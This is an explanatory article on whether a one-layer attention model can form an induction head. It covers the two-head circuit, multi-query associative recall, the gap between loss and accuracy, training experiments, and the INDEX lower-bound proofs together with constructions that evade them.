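# Can a one-layer attention model form an induction head? Expressive limits, loss drops and training curves

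## Background: induction heads, recall tests and what counts as one layer

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. It continues repeated patterns by finding an earlier copy of the current token (a word or a piece of a word) and making the model more likely to predict the token that came right after that copy. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a story, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" after another "Mrs".

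In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found induction heads in very small transformers with two attention layers, but not in those with one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads form during a short stretch of training in which the loss, a measure of prediction error, suddenly falls faster. The standard explanation of how they work requires two attention heads in successive layers, so one layer should not be enough. But when Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) trained one-layer transformers on a recall task in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, they saw a similar sudden drop in the loss, with no improvement in accuracy. That drop is hard to interpret partly because "induction head" and "one layer" each have several meanings.

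### How attention moves information

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens and, at every position, gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Each position holds a vector, a list of numbers that starts as an encoding of its token. Every layer adds to these vectors, and later layers can read what earlier layers added. Elhage and colleagues call the running total at each position the residual stream.

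In a plain transformer, attention is the only step that carries information from one position to another. An attention head computes three further vectors at each position by multiplying the residual stream by matrices that training has set. The *query* encodes what the current position should match. The *key* encodes what a position can be matched on. The *value* holds the content that the head passes along if a match succeeds. In the notation of Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, with softmax weights written out, position $i$ collects information from position $j$ as follows:

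$$s_{i,j} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i^{\top}\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}}}, \qquad \mathbf{c}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The score $s_{i,j}$ is large when the query and key point the same way. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output $\mathbf{c}_i$ is the weighted sum of the values. The sums stop at $i$ because a language model must not use the tokens it has to predict. A head "attends to" a token when the weight $\alpha$ on that token is large.

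Elhage and colleagues divide an attention head into two circuits. The query and key matrices form the **QK circuit**, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices form the **OV circuit**, which determines how attending to a given token affects the prediction. The circuits are separate enough that one can record a model's attention weights in one run and freeze them in a second. In an attention-only model, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

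Because the QK and OV circuits are separate, a head that learns two correct phrases can also promote incorrect mixtures of them. Suppose a single head has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit receives only "keep", not the preposition that attended to it, so the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this kind in one-layer models.

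### The two-step circuit, worked by hand

Okpekpe and Orvieto illustrate recall with the sequence A 6 I 9 C 7 P 1 S 4 D 2. If the next token is C, the model should predict 7, because 7 followed C earlier.

A single attention head has difficulty with this task. Its query at the final C can easily match the earlier C, but copying from that position yields another C. The head needs to attend to the 7, but the vector there initially encodes only the 7 and perhaps its position in the sequence, so it contains no information about C for the query to match.

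The induction circuit solves this in two steps.

1. A **previous-token head** in the first layer attends, from every position, to the position just before it, and adds what it finds there to the residual stream. The 6 now carries a tag meaning "preceded by A", the 9 carries "preceded by I", and the 7 carries "preceded by C". The head writes these tags everywhere, whichever key comes up later.
2. The **induction head** proper, in the second layer, builds its keys from the tags and ignores the tokens themselves. The query at the final C encodes C, and the only position with a matching key is the one that holds the 7. The OV circuit then copies the 7 into the prediction.

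If the matching key in the second step scores 5 and the other twelve positions score 0, the weight on the 7 is $e^5/(e^5+12)$, or about 0.93. A score of 10 would raise the weight above 0.999.

Elhage and colleagues use the term composition for one head reading what an earlier head wrote. They call this case K-composition because the tags go into the later head's keys. If the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, their induction heads attend to a special marker at the start and contribute nothing.

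Real heads are less neat than this. The previous-token head that Elhage and colleagues examined also put some weight on the current token and on the token two back. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the performance lost by deleting the head this recovered. It recovered 99% for the previous-token head and about 65% for the induction head. Letting the idealised induction head match two preceding tokens instead of one recovered another 10%. The previous-token head thus works almost exactly as described, but a trained induction head does noticeably more than the one-token rule.

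The circuit can also be built using positions, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of such heads in GPT-2. In the example, an earlier head at the final C would attend to the first C and copy its position, 5. A later head would add one to that number and attend to position 6, which holds the 7. This version also needs two heads in sequence, but it changes the later head's query instead of its keys. It works only in models that store positions in the residual stream.

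### Task success, attention pattern, circuit

A claim that a model "has an induction head" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others:

- **Task success:** the model gives the right answer on sequences of the form [A][B] … [A].
- **The attention pattern:** some head attends from the second A to the earlier B and raises the probability of B.
- **The two-head circuit:** the model contains an earlier head and a later head that produce this pattern by composition.

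Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its attention pattern, because tracing circuits through the weights of large models was too hard. They test heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where no continuation is more plausible than another and only the earlier occurrence of the sequence can help predict the next token. On ordinary text, a head that merely copies plausible-looking words could pass for an induction head.

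The *prefix-matching score* tests a head's QK circuit. It uses a sequence of 25 random tokens, repeated four times after a start marker, and averages the attention that each token places on the tokens that followed its earlier copies. The *copying score* tests the OV circuit. It also uses 25 random tokens, and compares how much the head raises the attended token's logit with how much it raises the logits of all the tokens in the sample, on a scale from −1 to 1.

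A head's prefix-matching and copying scores can differ widely. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues report one head that scores 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another head, which helps translate between English, French and German, scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. They count both as induction heads, and guess that later layers further process the translation head's output. A high prefix-matching score therefore shows where a head attends, but not how much the head itself contributes to the answer.

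Neither score requires the model to have a previous-token head. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that the prefix-matching score tracks a separate, weight-based measure of K-composition with previous-token heads. That link is empirical, and a single head could show the prefix-matching pattern if something other than an earlier head put the preceding token into its keys.

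Task success is the weakest evidence of a model's mechanism, because a model with no ordinary attention heads can pass a recall test, and a model with faint versions of both heads of the two-head circuit might still get nearly every answer wrong. The claim that one layer cannot form an induction head may be true if "induction head" means the circuit but false if it means the attention pattern. The attention pattern is the best default meaning, and "two-head circuit" should refer only to the usual way of producing it.

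### Associative recall and MQAR

Associative recall is the task of storing pairs and returning one member when given the other. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) traces it to models of human memory from 1969 and to the networks that John Hopfield proposed in 1982. In the usual synthetic version, a model sees a string of key-value pairs, then one key, and must produce that key's value. The example with A 6 I 9 C 7 has this form.

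Arora and colleagues noticed that this version had become too easy. Several architectures without attention solved it perfectly, yet still predicted real text worse than transformers did. On the Pile, a large text collection, tokens that called for recalling an earlier word pair made up 6.4% of the total but accounted for 82% of the average gap. The synthetic task had one query at a fixed place and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens, whereas real text needs many recalls at scattered places with a large vocabulary. They therefore proposed **multi-query associative recall (MQAR)**, which they ran with 8,192 tokens. For each position $i$ in a sequence $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the rule is:

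$$\text{if } x_j = x_i \text{ for some } j < i, \text{ output } x_{j+1}$$

Given A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 and then the queries A, C, F, E and B, the correct outputs are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. An induction head implements the same rule, so researchers often use MQAR to look for one. *ZeroS* (2026) describes MQAR as extending the older task from one fixed-position query to queries anywhere in the sequence. In the standard layout, which *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (2024) sets out, the pairs come first, the queries follow, and padding tokens fill the remaining space. Okpekpe and Orvieto used four sizes, from 64 tokens with 4 pairs to 512 tokens with 64 pairs, each with 100,000 training sequences and 3,000 test sequences.

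The MQAR generator draws new pairings for every sequence, so the information about which value belongs to which key exists only in the sequence itself. A model that had memorised "C is followed by 7" would gain essentially nothing on new data, because C may go with some other token in the next sequence. In natural language, "Obama" often follows "Barack", and a fixed table of such pairs predicts a fair amount of text without using the context.

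Papers differ in whether keys and values share a vocabulary. Okpekpe and Orvieto describe both as coming from a single vocabulary, so a token can be a key in one sequence and a value in another. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) instead divides the 8,192 tokens equally into keys and values. A model can then lower its loss a little by learning which half contains the answers and ruling out the other half, before it matches anything. This isn't possible with a shared vocabulary.

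### Loss and accuracy

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Loss curves in papers show the average over many predictions. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A certain and correct prediction has a loss of 0 nats, and a uniform guess over 8,192 tokens has a loss of $\ln 8192 \approx 9.01$ nats. Lowering the loss on a prediction by 1 nat multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 2.7.

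Accuracy is the share of queries on which the model's single most probable token is the right one. Okpekpe and Orvieto report it per pair, so 50% on a sequence with four pairs means that the model recalled two of the four values on average. Consider one query whose answer is 7, at three invented points in training:

| Point in training | Probability of 7 | Most probable wrong token | Loss (nats) | Top guess correct? |
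|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.61 | No |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.20 | No |
| Late | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 | Yes |

Between the early and middle points, the loss falls by 3.4 nats and accuracy does not change. After a further drop of 0.4 nats, the answer goes from wrong to right. Accuracy changes only when the top-ranked answer changes, so it can stay flat while shifts in probability lower the loss.

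### What counts as one layer

For Elhage and colleagues, a one-layer model has only a single attention layer between the input encoding and the output. Yang and colleagues define a layer as attention followed by a feed-forward network, a small network that processes each position separately. Okpekpe and Orvieto also include the feed-forward network in a layer, but it can follow either attention or a recurrent mixer. Olsson and colleagues trained small models with and without feed-forward networks.

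The feed-forward network changes little for the two-step circuit. It comes after attention, so it can transform a head's output, but it cannot add information about the preceding token to keys that the head has already used. It does matter for proofs about what one layer can compute, because it lets a model combine the outputs of several heads nonlinearly. A limit proved for attention alone does not automatically hold when a feed-forward network follows.

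Adding heads to a layer never supplies the missing step, because heads in the same layer run in parallel. The small models of Olsson and colleagues have twelve heads per layer, which all receive the same input, and none receives another's output. If a block's heads ran in sequence instead, the whole induction circuit might fit inside it, but the block would then perform two layers' worth of operations while being called one layer. A short convolution, a small filter that blends each position with a few adjacent ones, also makes the layer count ambiguous, because Okpekpe and Orvieto still call a model one-layer when such a filter sits in front of its attention. Counting how many times tokens can exchange information, and over what distance, is more informative than counting layers.

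A recurrent model mixes tokens without attention, by reading the sequence from left to right and updating a fixed-size summary, its state, at each token. State-space models (SSMs) are a modern family of recurrent models. The best known is Mamba, whose updates depend on the token it is reading. Okpekpe and Orvieto also count Hyena, which mixes tokens with long learned filters, as a recurrent model. Attention keeps every earlier token available, but the compute it needs grows with the square of the sequence length. A recurrent model needs less compute on long texts but has to fit all the pairs into its state, and Arora and colleagues prove that the state it needs grows with the number of pairs. Because a recurrent model reads C and then 7 in order, its state can still hold the C when the 7 arrives. This gives a single recurrent layer a way to link neighbouring tokens that a single plain attention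 layer lacks.

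## The case that an induction head needs two attention layers

A plain attention layer lacks this link because it computes each attention score from only two positions. In the sequence A 6 I 9 C 7 P 1 S 4 D 2 C, the score between the final C and the 7 depends only on the vectors at those two positions. In the first layer, the score would be the same if the token before the 7 were A instead of C.

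An induction head has to attend to the 7 because a C came before it. Olsson and colleagues conclude that this requires an earlier head, and therefore two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point by noting that, in the pattern [A][B] … [A], the vectors at B and at the second A initially share no information.

### Why a single head cannot track the preceding token

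The softmax complicates the argument a little. It divides every exponentiated score by a sum over all visible positions, so replacing the C before the 7 can change the weight on the 7 even though the score stays the same. But the ratio between the weights on two positions depends only on their own scores:

$$\frac{\alpha_{i,j}}{\alpha_{i,k}} = e^{\,s_{i,j}-s_{i,k}}$$

The sequences C 7 A 6 C and A 7 C 6 C both have a 7 at position 2, a 6 at position 4 and the query C at position 5. For any first-layer head, the ratio of the weight on the 7 to the weight on the 6 must therefore be the same in both sequences. An induction head must put more weight on the 7 in the first sequence and more on the 6 in the second, and no first-layer head can do both.

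This holds for both absolute and relative position encodings, because the two values and the query stay in the same positions. But the argument assumes that a token's key contains no information about its neighbours. Olsson and colleagues also tested "smeared keys", which blend each key with the one before it and so drop that assumption.

A single layer can contain either half of the circuit. Elhage and colleagues found a few heads in their one-layer models that attend mainly by relative position, including one that attends to the current or the previous token. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) studies this first half alone by training a single attention layer to copy each token into the next position. One-layer models also learn to copy tokens into their predictions, as the second half requires. But heads in the same layer cannot read each other's output.

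### What one-layer models learn instead

Elhage and colleagues worked out what their one-layer attention-only models compute by multiplying out the weights. The models' logits, the raw scores that a final softmax turns into next-token probabilities, are a sum of separate terms:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{i,j}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

Here $t_i$ indicates the token at position $i$, $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, and $W_U$ turns vectors into logits. $W^h_{OV}$ is the product of the output and value matrices of head $h$. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can represent only bigram statistics, or how often one token directly follows another.

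Each term in the double sum connects an earlier token, the current token (through the attention weight) and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call such a rule a skip-trigram. For example, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", the model raises the probability of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset". With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the matrix that lists one head's effects on the logits has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a large database, which has far too much content for anyone to hold in mind but no hidden algorithm.

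Most of the heads devote much of their capacity to copying. A copying head raises the probability of whatever token it attends to, and it attends to tokens that could plausibly come next. Elhage and colleagues counted such heads using the eigenvalues of the matrix $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, whereas the eigenvalues of 10 of the 12 heads were clearly skewed towards positive. Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to, but their reading of the individual entries agreed with the count.

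Copying heads let a model make some use of its context by raising the probability of words that have already appeared. But what they copy depends on what the model learned in training about which tokens tend to follow which. In the recall example, a copying head at the final C could learn that digits follow letters and raise the probability of all six digits, but nothing in that pattern would favor the 7. Training statistics don't help on repeated sequences of random tokens, yet the two-layer models' induction heads still found the right token.

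The "keep … in bay" errors have a related cause. A single head represents a rule about an earlier token $a$, the current token $b$ and the next token $c$ roughly as a product, $f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$, so neither factor depends on all three tokens. This form is even less suited to induction, because the head should promote the 7 only if the token before the 7 equals the current token, and that preceding token appears in neither factor.

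Elhage and colleagues found one kind of skip-trigram that partly mimics induction. Their tokenizer usually attaches the preceding space to a word, so " Ralph" in the middle of a sentence is one token. At the start of a paragraph, where there is no preceding space, the name splits into "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", some heads attend back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

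This works because the single token " Ralph" contains both the part to match and the part to predict, so the head needs no information from a neighbouring position. The association between "R", " Ralph" and "alph" is fixed in the weights, so the model can complete a name it saw often enough in training, but not a pair that first appears in the current text.

### Recalling two pairs with one layer

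Skip-trigrams understate what one attention layer can do. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. The head's output can therefore depend on combinations of earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues mention this softmax effect in a note, but a table of skip-trigrams leaves it out.

A very small recall task is enough to show the difference. Suppose that the keys A and C fill positions 1 and 3 in either order, the values 6 and 7 fill positions 2 and 4 in either order, and the query is always C:

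| Sequence | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| C 7 A 6 C | 7 |
| A 7 C 6 C | 6 |
| C 6 A 7 C | 6 |
| A 6 C 7 C | 7 |

No set of skip-trigrams can solve this task, even if the rules can depend on position. Under such rules, each earlier token adds a fixed amount to the model's preference for 7 over 6. The first and last sequences together contain the same tokens in the same positions as the middle two, so both pairs must have the same total preference. But a correct model must have a positive total for the first and last sequences and a negative total for the middle two.

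Two attention heads in one layer can solve it. At the final C, one head gives a score of 20 to a C at position 3, 10 to whatever is at position 2, and at most 0 to everything else. This head copies the value at position 2 unless there is a C at position 3, in which case it attends to that C and adds nothing to the prediction. The other head does the same with a C at position 1 and the value at position 4. In each of the four sequences, exactly one head copies a value, and that value is correct. Standard attention can produce these scores by adding a term for matching tokens to a term for position.

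Neither head is an induction head, because each serves only one slot in a fixed layout. This design needs one head per pair, whereas an induction head in a second layer can handle a pair anywhere in the text. The argument from attention scores thus rules out an induction head in one plain attention layer, but not success on a small enough recall task. Formal lower bounds address how large a one-layer model must be as the task grows. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) gives a two-layer construction for a broader version of induction, in which the next token can depend on any fixed number of preceding tokens.

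### One-layer models in training

Olsson and colleagues made the two-layer requirement widely known through experiments on 34 transformers. Throughout training, they measured *in-context learning*, meaning how much a model's predictions improve as it sees more of a text. Their score is the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. Early in training, the score was below 0.15 nats. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

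The final score was about the same for models of very different sizes. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window. The loss curve also showed a bump, where the loss had been falling more and more slowly and then fell faster for a while. Olsson and colleagues report that this was the only time in training that this happened, and they found no scheduled change in the training settings that could explain it.

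Unlike the multi-layer models, the one-layer model showed no bump in its loss, formed no induction heads, and never developed much in-context learning. The loss curves of the small multi-layer models first separated from the one-layer curve at the bump.

Olsson and colleagues call this comparison "pretty weak evidence by itself", since one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many other ways. The shared timing is also weaker evidence than it would be from 34 independent runs, because all the models saw the same tokens in the same order, apart from the runs that varied the dataset. They got better evidence by deleting induction heads from small attention-only models after training, which removed almost all the in-context learning. The one-layer model therefore probably scored poorly because it had no induction heads, although the experiment involved only models that had them.

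In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) compared one and two layers on data designed to require induction. They generated sequences of characters from a 65-character vocabulary. Usually, the next character followed the bigram statistics of Shakespeare's text, which a model can learn once and reuse. But a few characters were triggers, and each sequence had its own rule for what came after them. For example, "b" might follow every "a" in one sequence, and a different character might follow every "a" in the next. A model can learn the rule for a trigger only by looking at what followed it earlier in the same sequence, so Bietti and colleagues measured accuracy from each trigger's second appearance onwards.

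A two-layer transformer with feed-forward blocks reached over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. The two-layer model had learned the usual induction circuit. Its induction head was active mainly for the triggers when they were fixed, and for any repeated character when they varied.

The one-layer score of 55% is far above the 1.5% expected from uniform guessing over 65 characters, but character frequency could explain some of the difference, so the score does not show that one layer performed half of the induction. The output characters are unusually common in these sequences. If a trigger makes up a tenth of a 256-character sequence, its output appears about 25 extra times, while an average character appears only about four times. A head that spreads its attention over the whole sequence can detect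 this without matching anything to the trigger.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) reports that models used frequency in this way. The transformers had to predict sequences in which each token depended on the one before, with new probabilities for every sequence. They first predicted from how often each token had appeared in the sequence, then shifted abruptly to using the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. In MQAR, frequency gives no such clue, because each pair appears only once before its query. A one-layer model should therefore do worse there than on the data of Bietti and colleagues.

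Bietti and colleagues' comparison also changes the number of heads. Their two-layer model had one head in each layer, so removing a layer halved the total. The two-pair example shows that extra heads can sometimes make up for a missing layer, so a one-layer model with many heads would have been a fairer control. Bietti and colleagues suggest only that the gap "may be related" to the difficulty of modelling three-way interactions with one attention layer.

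### Later controls

Research since then has mostly confirmed the two-layer account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still says an induction head needs help from heads in earlier layers, though it adds that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tested whether models could complete a string that had appeared once before in the context. The models that learned to do this learned it suddenly, and two of the heads responsible showed the expected patterns, one attending to the previous token and the other copying.

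*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) directly tests the effect of depth on a synthetic matching task. One-layer models failed the task. In a two-layer model with nine heads per layer, no head attended mainly to the previous position or to the position after the match at training step 120. By step 200, when the loss had dropped, the first-layer heads attended to the previous position and the second-layer heads attended to the position after the match. This split is good evidence that training finds the circuit the theory predicts, because the two layers could have divided the work in other ways.

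Muşat and colleagues traced a similar drop in the loss to individual parts of the circuit. They trained a simplified two-layer model to return the label of a queried item from a list of item-label pairs. Under idealised conditions, including weights that all start at zero, they proved that training can change the model in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. In their experiments, only three of these changes grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the query match that item, and one outputs the label. When they allowed only these three changes, the loss fell in almost the same way, and slightly sooner. In this model, at least, the loss drops because a two-layer induction circuit forms.

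Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the closest comparison on ordinary text in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained one-layer and two-layer attention-only models, with eight heads per layer, on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile. The two-layer model was only about 9% larger because most of the parameters were outside the attention layers. Overall size therefore explains little of the difference between the models' results, although the two-layer model had twice as many heads.

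The two models developed similarly at first. At 900 steps, both had finished learning bigram statistics and were beginning to use position and to predict common sequences of three or four tokens. The two-layer model went on to develop previous-token heads, mainly from step 6,500, and then induction heads, which formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000 as its in-context learning clearly improved.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, compared the predictions of the same kind of two-layer model with those of a trained one-layer model. The predictions began to diverge around the time previous-token heads formed. This timing is more informative than a difference at the end of training, because it shows that the split began when the two-layer model started to build something that one layer cannot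 use.

Hoogland and colleagues tracked bigrams, longer sequences and the use of position in the one-layer model, but they did not report induction scores for it. Their prefix-matching score would also be a poor test of a one-layer model. As they describe it, the score measures attention from the second A to the first A, rather than to the B that follows. A single head can easily learn to attend to identical tokens, so a one-layer model could score well without any induction. This matters less for the two-layer model, because the heads in question also read from the previous-token heads and appeared as in-context learning improved.

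The loss curves are less tidy than those of Olsson and colleagues. Hoogland and colleagues mention a "noticeable bump" in the loss of their one-layer model, though they do not say whether the loss rose or fell faster. The bump came after their measure of the model's complexity fell temporarily between steps 400 and 900. They did not investigate why it fell, but the timing suggests the cause was the change from bigrams to longer sequences.

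Conversely, Wang and colleagues note that the stages of a two-layer model's development, including the formation of the induction circuit, may not be visible in the overall training loss. The stages become clearer when the loss is measured on data with many repeated patterns, such as computer code. A two-layer model can therefore form induction heads without an obvious bump in its overall loss. Because a one-layer language model can also show a bump for reasons unrelated to induction, the sudden change that Okpekpe and Orvieto saw in a one-layer model's loss does not directly contradict the two-layer account.

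## What the impossibility proofs show and what they leave open

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can solve the induction task only if its size grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. One plain attention layer cannot form an induction head, and this limit also covers any other way the layer might produce the right answers.

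In their version of the task, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a special symbol if there is none. They measure the model's size as the product $hmp$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ is the width (the length of the model's vectors) and $p$ is the precision in bits. A model uses $p$ bits if rounding its vectors and head outputs to $p$ bits leaves its answers unchanged.

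### The INDEX game

The proof uses a game called INDEX from communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something together. Alice holds $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and Bob holds a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$, which Alice doesn't know. She sends him one message, and he must then name the bit $f_{i^*}$.

Alice's message must be at least $k$ bits long. With $k = 4$, she could hold any of 16 strings, but a three-bit message can take only eight forms, so some strings must share a message. Suppose 1011 and 1001, which differ in the third bit, share one. If Bob's number is 3, he gives the same answer for both strings and is wrong for one of them.

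Sanford and colleagues turn the game into an input for a transformer by placing a token of Bob's before each of Alice's bits:

$$(e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, ?)$$

Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and all his other tokens to 0. If Alice holds 1011 and Bob holds 3, the sequence is:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |
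| Who knows it | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Both |

The only earlier "?" is at position 5, and a 1 follows it. This 1 is Alice's third bit, so Bob wins the game if the model performs induction at the last position.

### Splitting the attention sum

Alice and Bob can run the transformer together. Both know its weights, but each knows only some of the tokens. At the final position, each component of a head's output has the form:

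$$\frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

Here $Z_A$ is the sum of the exponentiated attention scores at Alice's positions, and $A$ is the same sum with each term multiplied by that position's value. $Z_B$ and $B$ are the corresponding sums for Bob's positions and the final "?".

Alice can compute $A$ and $Z_A$ alone, because the query always comes from "?" and a first-layer head cannot take the preceding token into account when it scores one of her bits.

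Suppose, as an invented example, that the exponentiated scores are 2 for a 1, 1 for a 0 and 3 for a "?", and that a 1 has value 1 while the other tokens have value 0. Alice's bits 1011 give $Z_A = 7$ and $A = 6$. Bob's tokens and the final "?" give $Z_B = 9$ and $B = 0$, so the head's output is 6/16. Alice only needs to send 7 and 6. But the strings 0111, 1101 and 1110 would give the same two numbers, so this head cannot answer every question correctly. A head that also used position could tell the strings apart, but only if its numbers had enough digits.

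In the proof, Alice sends the average $A/Z_A$ and the logarithm of $Z_A$, because the raw sums can be enormous. A value vector has $m$ components, so each head requires $m$ averages and one logarithm. Sanford and colleagues show that rounding these numbers to $3p$ bits of precision lets Bob recover the head's output to within $2^{-p}$. The whole message therefore takes at most $C\,hmp$ bits, where $C$ is a constant. Since INDEX requires at least $k$ bits, and the sequence has length $n = 2k + 1$:

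$$C\,hmp \;\ge\; k = \frac{n-1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad hmp = \Omega(n)$$

The notation $\Omega(n)$ means "growing at least in proportion to $n$". For the example with $k = 4$, the bound requires only that $C\,hmp$ be at least 4.

After receiving the message, Bob applies the model's output function himself, so the size of that function doesn't affect the message. The bound therefore also holds when a feed-forward network of any size follows the attention layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) applies the same game to the task of following one edge of a graph, and shows that the size of a one-layer model must grow in proportion to the number of edges.

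### What "exponentially larger" compares

Sanford and colleagues write that a one-layer transformer must be "exponentially larger" than a two-layer one. Their lower bound on the one-layer model's size grows linearly with the sequence length $n$, not exponentially. It is exponential relative to the size of the two-layer model, which needs to grow only like $\log n$ because two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and about $\log n$ bits of precision. Going from 512 to 1,024 tokens doubles the lower bound for one layer but raises $\log_2 n$ only from 9 to 10.

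The abstract of *What One Cannot, Two Can* leaves out this comparison and describes the required single layer as "exponentially large". Yang and colleagues correctly state that a single layer fails if its size grows more slowly than the length of the sequence.

The required size also does not grow exponentially with input length. In *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025) constructed a one-layer transformer of size order $N \log N$ that recalls values from a list of key-value pairs, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. They also adapted the INDEX proof to show that the size must be at least $\tfrac{1}{3} N \log_2 N$. In their version, Alice holds $N$ values instead of $N$ bits, and each value takes $\log_2 N$ bits to send. The two bounds match up to a constant factor.

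### The bound at the size of trained models

Sanford and colleagues don't apply their bound to particular models. The following rough arithmetic is not theirs, but it shows how little the bound constrains models of ordinary size. For one head of width 2,048 at 32 bits:

$$hmp = 1 \times 2{,}048 \times 32 = 65{,}536$$

This is far above a sequence length of 256 or 512. Trained models may not use all 32 bits reliably, but even with one reliable bit per number the product would be 2,048.

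The constant makes little difference. Hampe and colleagues bound Alice's message at $3hmp$ bits, which is 196,608 bits for this head. With that bound, the INDEX proof would rule out the head only for sequences longer than about 393,000 tokens.

MQAR has a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, so each value carries 13 bits. Sixty-four values carry 832 bits, so $hmp$ would have to be at least 278. A single head of width 9 at 32-bit precision meets this bound, with $hmp = 288$. The theorem therefore cannot explain why one-layer attention fails on MQAR in practice. It becomes informative when sequences grow very long while the model stays the same size.

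### Storing the whole context

The bound does not limit the output function, so a wide attention layer can store the whole context and the feed-forward network can do the lookup. The one-layer transformer of Hampe and colleagues does this with a single head.

In one construction, each token in the vocabulary gets its own number, and the weights are chosen so that the token's exponentiated score equals that number. The value at each position is a vector with a 1 in that position's coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The head therefore outputs its attention weights in order, and each weight identifies the token at that position.

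For example, let A, C, 6 and 7 have the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. Two of the sequences from the earlier argument about attention scores then give these outputs:

| Sequence | Attention weights, positions 1 to 5 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| C 7 A 6 C | 2/12, 4/12, 1/12, 3/12, 2/12 | 7 |
| A 7 C 6 C | 1/12, 4/12, 2/12, 3/12, 2/12 | 6 |

The feed-forward network can recover the whole sequence from this list. The final position still holds the vector of its own token, C, and the network can use this vector to convert the fractions back into token numbers. The network can then find the earlier C and output the token after it.

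In both sequences, the head attends most to the 7 because 7 has the highest number, so it does no matching. The model therefore succeeds at the task without an induction head, whether that term means the attention pattern or the two-head circuit.

This construction needs one coordinate for each position and one more for the token's identity, so a list of 64 pairs followed by one query would need a width of only 130. The feed-forward network adds more to the model's size because it has to contain the whole lookup procedure. Hampe and colleagues show that the number of parameters it needs is at most polynomial in $N$, but $hmp$ does not include them.

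Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, points out that with unlimited precision, an attention layer can encode its whole input, and a large enough feed-forward network can then compute any function of it. Limits on such models therefore have to account for the size of the feed-forward network. In one of Kozachinskiy's tasks, the first entry in a list points to another entry, and the model must answer a question about that other entry. With one attention head, either the width or the size of the feed-forward network must grow at least as fast as some power of the list's length.

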